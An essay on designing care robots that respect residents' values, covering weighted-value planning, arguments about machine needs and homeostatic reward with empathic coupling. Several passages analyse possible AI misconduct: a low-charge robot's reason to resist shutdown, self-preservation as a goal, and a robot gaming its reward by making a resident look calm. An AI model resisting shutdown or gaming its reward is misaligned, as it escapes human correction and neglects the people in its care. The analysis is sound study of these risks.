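Residents of one care home also differ, which is a reason to let each of them adjust the robot's priorities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, describe a way to do this with numbers. Their system, ValuePlanner, describes the effect of each action as a list of gains in several values, multiplies each gain by a weight and adds the results. A language model proposes goals, and a conventional planning program rejects any that it can't reach. Zhang and colleagues' weights describe a simulated agent's own personality in a home with nobody else in it, but a designer could use the same sum for a resident's priorities. The gains below are invented:

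| Action | Safety | Privacy | Equal weights | Safety counts 5 times | Privacy counts 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | +6 | −8 | −2 | 22 | −34 |
| Knock and call out | +4 | −1 | 3 | 19 | −1 |
| Carry on with the laundry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the weights are equal, the robot knocks. If safety counts five times as much as the other values, it opens the door, and if privacy counts five times as much, it carries on with the laundry. Because the software does the arithmetic, the robot can't fall back on a language model's default priorities, as the models in RobotValues often did. But the robot still needs an estimate of how much each action affects the resident's safety and privacy, and models have been worse at judging the effects of actions than at spotting dangers.

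The last column also shows why weights alone are not enough. In a weighted sum, a large enough weight on one value can outweigh any danger, so a resident who cares a lot about privacy could be left on the floor all night. A fixed limit would prevent this. For example, the robot could call a carer whenever someone fails to answer for five minutes, whatever the weights. Limits make most sense for severe harms that are hard to undo, while preferences about knocking, tidying or conversation can safely vary between residents.

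Even a fixed limit favours some values over others. A resident may understand the risk of lying injured and still prefer it to having a male carer see her undressed. The care home could send a female carer instead, but only if someone has asked the resident beforehand and the robot knows whom to call.

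## Would a robot with needs of its own understand ours better?

If a robot waits too long outside a bathroom door, the resident may be lying inside with a broken hip, but the robot loses nothing. The methods described so far give a robot information about what people need, and a reward function or a list of rules that makes it act on that information, but they leave the robot with nothing at stake. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think a machine can't understand what matters to people until something matters to it.

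### Nothing to lose

The problem with AI, according to the American philosopher John Haugeland, "is that it doesn't give a damn" (quoted in Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte's *Mind the matter*, 2022). His argument is about ordinary language. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* summarises it as the claim that computers have no sense of a self that events can diminish, as shame, guilt and embarrassment diminish people. Some stories make sense only to a listener who has that sense, and somebody who didn't see why a story was embarrassing couldn't translate it properly.

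Suppose a resident wets the bed and tells the robot that she spilled water on her sheets. A good carer would change the sheets without comment. A robot that corrected her would be right about what happened but would have missed why she said it.

Language models have weakened this argument as a prediction. They rate the emotional side of words much as people do, and a current model could probably explain the resident's remark if asked. The argument survives only as a claim about what understanding is. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies that claim to language models and argues that understanding is impossible without care and the capacity to take responsibility. No test of a model's answers could refute this, so it gives engineers little they can use.

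Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, reached a similar view from biology. In her Aeon essay *Robot says* (2018), she holds that computers can't have needs, cravings or desires. In a passage that *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018) quotes, she ties needs to systems that exist autonomously, which for her means living organisms. Wiggins's distinction between kinds of need makes her point clearer. A boiler needs servicing only if somebody wants hot water, whereas a resident needs water whatever anybody wants. On Boden's view, all of a machine's needs are like the boiler's.

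Boden concluded that robots won't want to take over society, because a computer's goals are "empty of feeling", a phrase quoted in The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). She also concluded that relying too much on computer "carers" would betray the dignity of the people in their charge, since, as *Cold equations in the care vacuum* quotes her, none of them "can really care". The first conclusion is less comforting than it sounds, because a robot can do harm without wanting anything, as the one that slid a rug over the spilled tea did.

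Critics asked why an artefact couldn't have needs. *Meh bots* (2018), a response to the lecture behind the essay, agrees that no current computer has anything like human motivation but finds no convincing explanation of why one never could. Harrison and colleagues suggest treating life as a way of being organised rather than a particular material. A system that had to keep acting to go on existing would then have needs, even if it were made of plastic. They cite the cognitive scientist Tom Froese, who calls this precariousness "the original reason why things matter to that individual being". If he is right, Boden's argument applies to today's computers but not to every possible machine.

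### Building a machine that can come to harm

The best-known proposal for a machine with needs of its own is *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, by the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019). It is based on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps variables such as temperature and energy within survivable limits. Man and Damasio argue that self-preservation should underlie an intelligent agent's other goals. They say that in organisms with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing, and that a machine that regulated itself in a similar way might acquire something equivalent.

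The robot needs a body that can fail. A small cut does little harm to a metal robot, but a cut through soft skin could damage what lies underneath, and sensors in the skin would let the robot detect the damage and repair it. Engineers have made some of the parts, including electronic skins that locate damage and circuits that heal themselves. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes Man and Damasio's hope that a robot concerned with its own survival would find its own values, "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". They are more cautious about whether such robots would have experiences, saying in a passage quoted by Nerdist that the robots might behave better by acting as if they had feelings, even if they never had an inner life like ours.

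The roboticist Minoru Asada put a model of the nervous system for pain into a robot, as Chella (2023) describes in *Artificial consciousness*. Asada's design also simulates mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. The robot should then get the same signal from seeing damage to somebody else as it gets from damage to itself. Asada regards this emotional contagion as a first step towards empathy, and empathy as a basis for morality.

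Work on artificial empathy mostly teaches machines to recognise emotions and respond with suitable words. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, warn that the result resembles a sociopath, who can do both without caring what happens to anyone. They conclude that a safe machine must itself be vulnerable. Damasio tells Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, that such an AI would have to behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". He recently received a US patent for the approach.

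### How a need becomes a reward

Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced in 2011, turns this idea into arithmetic. Each internal variable has a set point, the value at which the body works best. The drive, *D*, measures how far the variables are from their set points taken together. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

reward = *β*(*D* before − *D* after)

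Here *β* only sets the scale and does not measure how reliably a person chooses. The examples below use *β* = 1.

Suppose a robot has two variables. Its charge has a set point of 80 per cent, and its battery temperature has a set point of 25 °C. Count every 10 percentage points of charge and every 5 °C as one unit, and let the drive be the sum of the squared distances. The robot is at 50 per cent and 35 °C, so it is three units short of charge and two units too hot, and its drive is 3² + 2² = 13. It can do one of three things:

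| Action | Charge after | Temperature after | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge fast | 70% | 40 °C | 1² + 3² = 10 | 3 |
| Charge slowly | 60% | 35 °C | 2² + 2² = 8 | 5 |
| Wait and cool down | 40% | 25 °C | 4² + 0² = 16 | −3 |

The robot charges slowly without needing a rule about overheating, because its drive already balances heat against charge. The value of an action also depends on the state of the robot's body. A gain of 10 points is worth 5 when the robot is three units short but only 1 when it is one unit short, much as a sandwich is worth more to a hungry person.

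This kind of reward prevents the exploit that let the cleaning robot earn points by tipping out its dust. A homeostatic robot that runs its battery down loses exactly as much reward as it later gains by recharging, apart from any discount on later rewards.

### What makes her thirst count

Nothing in the formula so far mentions anyone else. Suppose a resident is six units short of water, so that her own drive is 36. Bringing her a drink would reduce it to 4, but the trip would cost the robot 10 points of charge and raise its drive from 13 to 20. A designer who wants the robot to go can add her drive to its own, with a weight *w*:

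*D* = *D*<sub>robot</sub> + *w* × *D*<sub>resident</sub>

| Action | Robot's drive | Resident's drive | Reward if *w* = 0 | Reward if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge slowly | 13 → 8 | 36 → 36 | 5 | 5 |
| Bring water | 13 → 20 | 36 → 4 | −7 | 9 |

If *w* is 0, the robot charges itself. A perfect sensor for her thirst would not change that, because the information doesn't alter the reward for either action. If *w* is 0.5, the robot brings the water. If *w* is 0.25, the trip earns only 1 point, so the robot charges itself first.

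Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested this in simulation, with *w* set to 0.5. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh to a neighbour who had none. In the simplest version, two agents each have high or low energy, and high energy has a one-in-ten chance of turning low at each step. Only one agent, the possessor, has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. Each variant of the possessor learned by trial and error.

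In Yoshida and Man's experiments, an agent that had food hardly ever shared it if it regulated only its own energy, even when it could see its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. It began to share only when its partner's drive counted towards its own, which they call affective empathy. An agent with affective empathy alone kept both alive by passing food all the time. An agent that could also see its partner's energy shared more selectively, when that energy was low.

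In a care home, a robot driven to relieve a resident's thirst but unable to tell when she was thirsty might bring her drinks all afternoon, even if her doctor had limited her fluids.

In a second simulation, the possessor had to fetch food and carry it along a row of five squares. It also had to infer its partner's energy from an outward "expression", a set of five numbers. The runs lasted as long as both agents survived:

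| What the possessor had | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
| Partner's state as information only | 342–356 |
| Partner's drive coupled to its own | 2,147 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 |

The ranges cover two ways of supplying the information. A partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the possessors in the first row gave almost no help.

In a third simulation, both agents could move freely, and either might have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Each would sometimes need rescuing, but only coupled agents learned to rescue one another.

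These results count against part of the original proposal. Man and Damasio hoped that a vulnerable machine would discover its values, but concern for the partner appeared only after the researchers wrote it into the formula. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier version of the work, concludes that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis.

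The simulations also didn't include a coupled agent without needs of its own, so there is no way to tell what those needs contributed. The term *w* × *D*<sub>resident</sub> is an ordinary part of a reward function. A designer could give it to a robot with no drive of its own, and that robot would bring the water too.

### Reading another's need from one's own

Having needs might still help a robot to recognise them in others, and Yoshida and Man's simulations show one way this could work. A fixed formula determines each agent's expression from its energy. The possessor can observe both its own energy and its own expression, so it can learn to infer energy from expression, and it then does the same with its partner's expression. When the researchers skipped this training, survival in the coupled conditions fell to between 1,125 and 1,628 steps.

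A person does something similar when she sees a neighbour shivering and fetches a blanket. Her response helps because both of them shiver for the same reason. Yoshida and Man assumed this kind of similarity by giving both agents the same formula, and they say the method depends on some physiological similarity.

A care robot's needs differ from a resident's, so it could misread her by reasoning from its own case. Suppose the robot moves slowly when its battery is low. It sees a resident moving slowly and infers that she is short of energy and needs a meal, when she is actually slow because of arthritis. To get this right, the robot would have to learn what slowness means in people from records, text or staff, and a robot without needs could learn it from the same sources. Reasoning from its own case also fails when a need doesn't show, as can happen when a resident is dehydrated.

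The coupling has a similar gap, because the robot needs the resident's set points as well as her present state to calculate *D*<sub>resident</sub>. In the simulations, both agents had the same set point. Residents' set points differ, and the robot can't infer them from its own battery.

Supporters can answer that the likeness may be more abstract. A robot that had to protect itself might learn what all needs have in common, such as that they get worse if ignored and compete with one another. The patients born without pain sometimes failed to realise that an injury must hurt, which gives this idea some support, but a robot with a battery and a soft skin would have much less in common with other people than they do. People also meet needs they can't have felt, as a vet does when she treats a cow for bloat.

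### What the two sides dispute

Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) distinguish weak from strong alignment in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*. A weakly aligned system behaves in line with human values because of its instructions or training, without understanding those values. Strong alignment requires the ability to understand what the values are, reason about what agents intend, and represent what actions will cause.

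They think weak alignment is enough for a simple value. A designer can list the personal data that a robot mustn't disclose, and the robot can protect privacy in that sense without knowing why anyone minds. Dignity is harder because nobody can list everything that offends it. A robot with a good list would never send out a picture of a resident in the bath, but it might still leave her undressed on a chair, with the door open, while it went to look for a towel.

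Khamassi and colleagues questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. All nine answers to questions that named dignity were satisfactory. In four scenarios, a value was at risk but the question didn't point to it. Of those twelve results, one was a clear success and two were mixed. The test was small and the models are now old, but the results fit the finding that models' answers cover more of what matters to people when they are asked about it than when they aren't.

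None of the three abilities is a feeling. Khamassi and colleagues say that a system needn't think as people do to have them, and that it could understand values in their technical sense without having intentions. A robot with no needs could therefore be strongly aligned if its model of people were good enough. Haugeland's followers would deny that such a robot could have the first ability, because they think only someone with dignity to lose can understand dignity.

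A more practical worry on Man and Damasio's side is that understanding may not lead to good behaviour. A swindler who befriends lonely residents has all three abilities. He understands that they value company, sees that they mean to be kind, and correctly predicts what a sad story will bring him. Khamassi and colleagues accept that a system with these abilities could be misaligned if it ranked values differently or meant to do harm.

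Both sides agree that matching people's behaviour is not enough, and that a robot should be able to work out intentions and effects. They disagree about whether an agent must have something at stake to understand a value, and whether an agent with nothing at stake can be trusted to act on what it understands.

The swindler is a problem for both. He shows that reading people well doesn't stop someone from harming them, as do the possessors that saw their partners' hunger and kept eating. But he also has needs of his own, which are why he wants the money. Crable makes the same comparison with sociopaths, who feel little concern for other people's pain but fear consequences for themselves. If human sociopaths can be hungry, frightened and mortal without caring about anyone else, a soft skin and a battery won't make a robot care. *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* examines how far the comparison holds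 and describes AIs and psychopaths as agents that can reason but lack the moral emotions.

The best reply is that a general aversion to harm might extend to situations that no rule mentions. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist in Damasio's institute, points out in Crable's article that a flexible system will be able to do harmful things nobody anticipated, so rules can't cover them all. The reply is plausible, but a reward function that included residents' welfare might extend to those situations as well. Nobody has compared the two approaches in a robot.

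Crable's description of the plan also suggests that it still depends on the designers' judgement. Undesired actions would upset the machine's internal balance, and good ones would steady it. Somebody still has to decide which actions are undesired, which is the problem of value alignment.

*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that the empathy an AI needs depends on its role. An AI care assistant should convey sensitivity to people's needs, beliefs and vulnerabilities so that they feel comfortable using it. A resident who has wet the bed needs a robot that changes the sheets without comment, and she may even prefer one that can't feel disgust.

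### A rival for the charger

A robot with needs has interests that can compete with a resident's. In the worked example, the robot charged itself while the resident went thirsty unless the weight *w* was above 0.375. A designer can raise *w*, but the more reliably the robot puts people first, the less its own needs influence what it does.

Self-preservation is the conflict that worries people most, but the reward formula makes it less alarming than it is in stories. Reward comes only from a fall in drive, so a robot at its set points has nothing more to gain and no reason to resist somebody switching it off. A robot low on charge does have a reason, because it could still gain reward by recharging first. If designers also made survival a goal in itself, as Man and Damasio propose, even a robot at its set points would have a reason to resist.

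Man and Damasio acknowledge the danger. They suggest that a robot with feelings would be safe if it also knew the feelings of others, and they offer two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Asimov put self-protection last in his three laws, but in their proposal it is part of the motive for everything else the robot does. Science News calls their confidence "a bit optimistic".

Coupling also lets a robot cheat. If it reads a resident's distress from her face, its drive falls when she looks calm, whether or not she is well. Turning up the television might make her look calm with less effort than finding out why she is upset. This is the same problem as the carer's photograph of the clean floor. Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't cheat this way, because feeding the partner was the only thing they could do for it.

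### Could it suffer?

If the proposal worked as its supporters hope, the robot might have experiences that were bad for it. Chella reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has, for this reason, called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness research until 2050. The suffering could be widespread, because a factory could make thousands of copies of such a robot.

Chella describes one reply, from Metzinger himself and from Agarwal and Edelman, who have discussed whether a machine could be conscious without suffering, perhaps in states like those Buddhist meditators describe. That would spare the robot, but it would also seem to defeat the proposal's purpose, because a robot that registered damage with perfect calm would be close to the machine Haugeland complained about.

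The supposed benefit of giving a robot needs is hard to separate from the risk of making it suffer. If a high drive feels bad to the robot, something matters to it, but its makers have built a creature that can be in distress. If a drive is only a number that software reduces, nobody suffers, but nothing matters to the robot either. Man and Damasio avoid the moral problem of suffering when they write of robots acting as if they had feelings, but they settle for better behaviour, which other methods might also provide.

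Nobody knows whether a homeostatic robot would be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation alone can produce consciousness. In *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious*, Ball reports that Seth thinks the brain's physical material matters and says living systems have "skin in the game" because they actively maintain themselves, though he doesn't rule out consciousness in other materials. On that view, a chatbot is unlikely to be conscious, and a robot that had to maintain its own body would be a somewhat better candidate.

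In the meantime, people's beliefs about whether machines have feelings will have effects. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* warns that machines with rights might be impossible to turn off even when they act against our interests, and that people who think a machine has feelings are easier to exploit. A smaller and more common effect could appear in care homes, where a resident who believes the robot gets tired may stop calling it at night.
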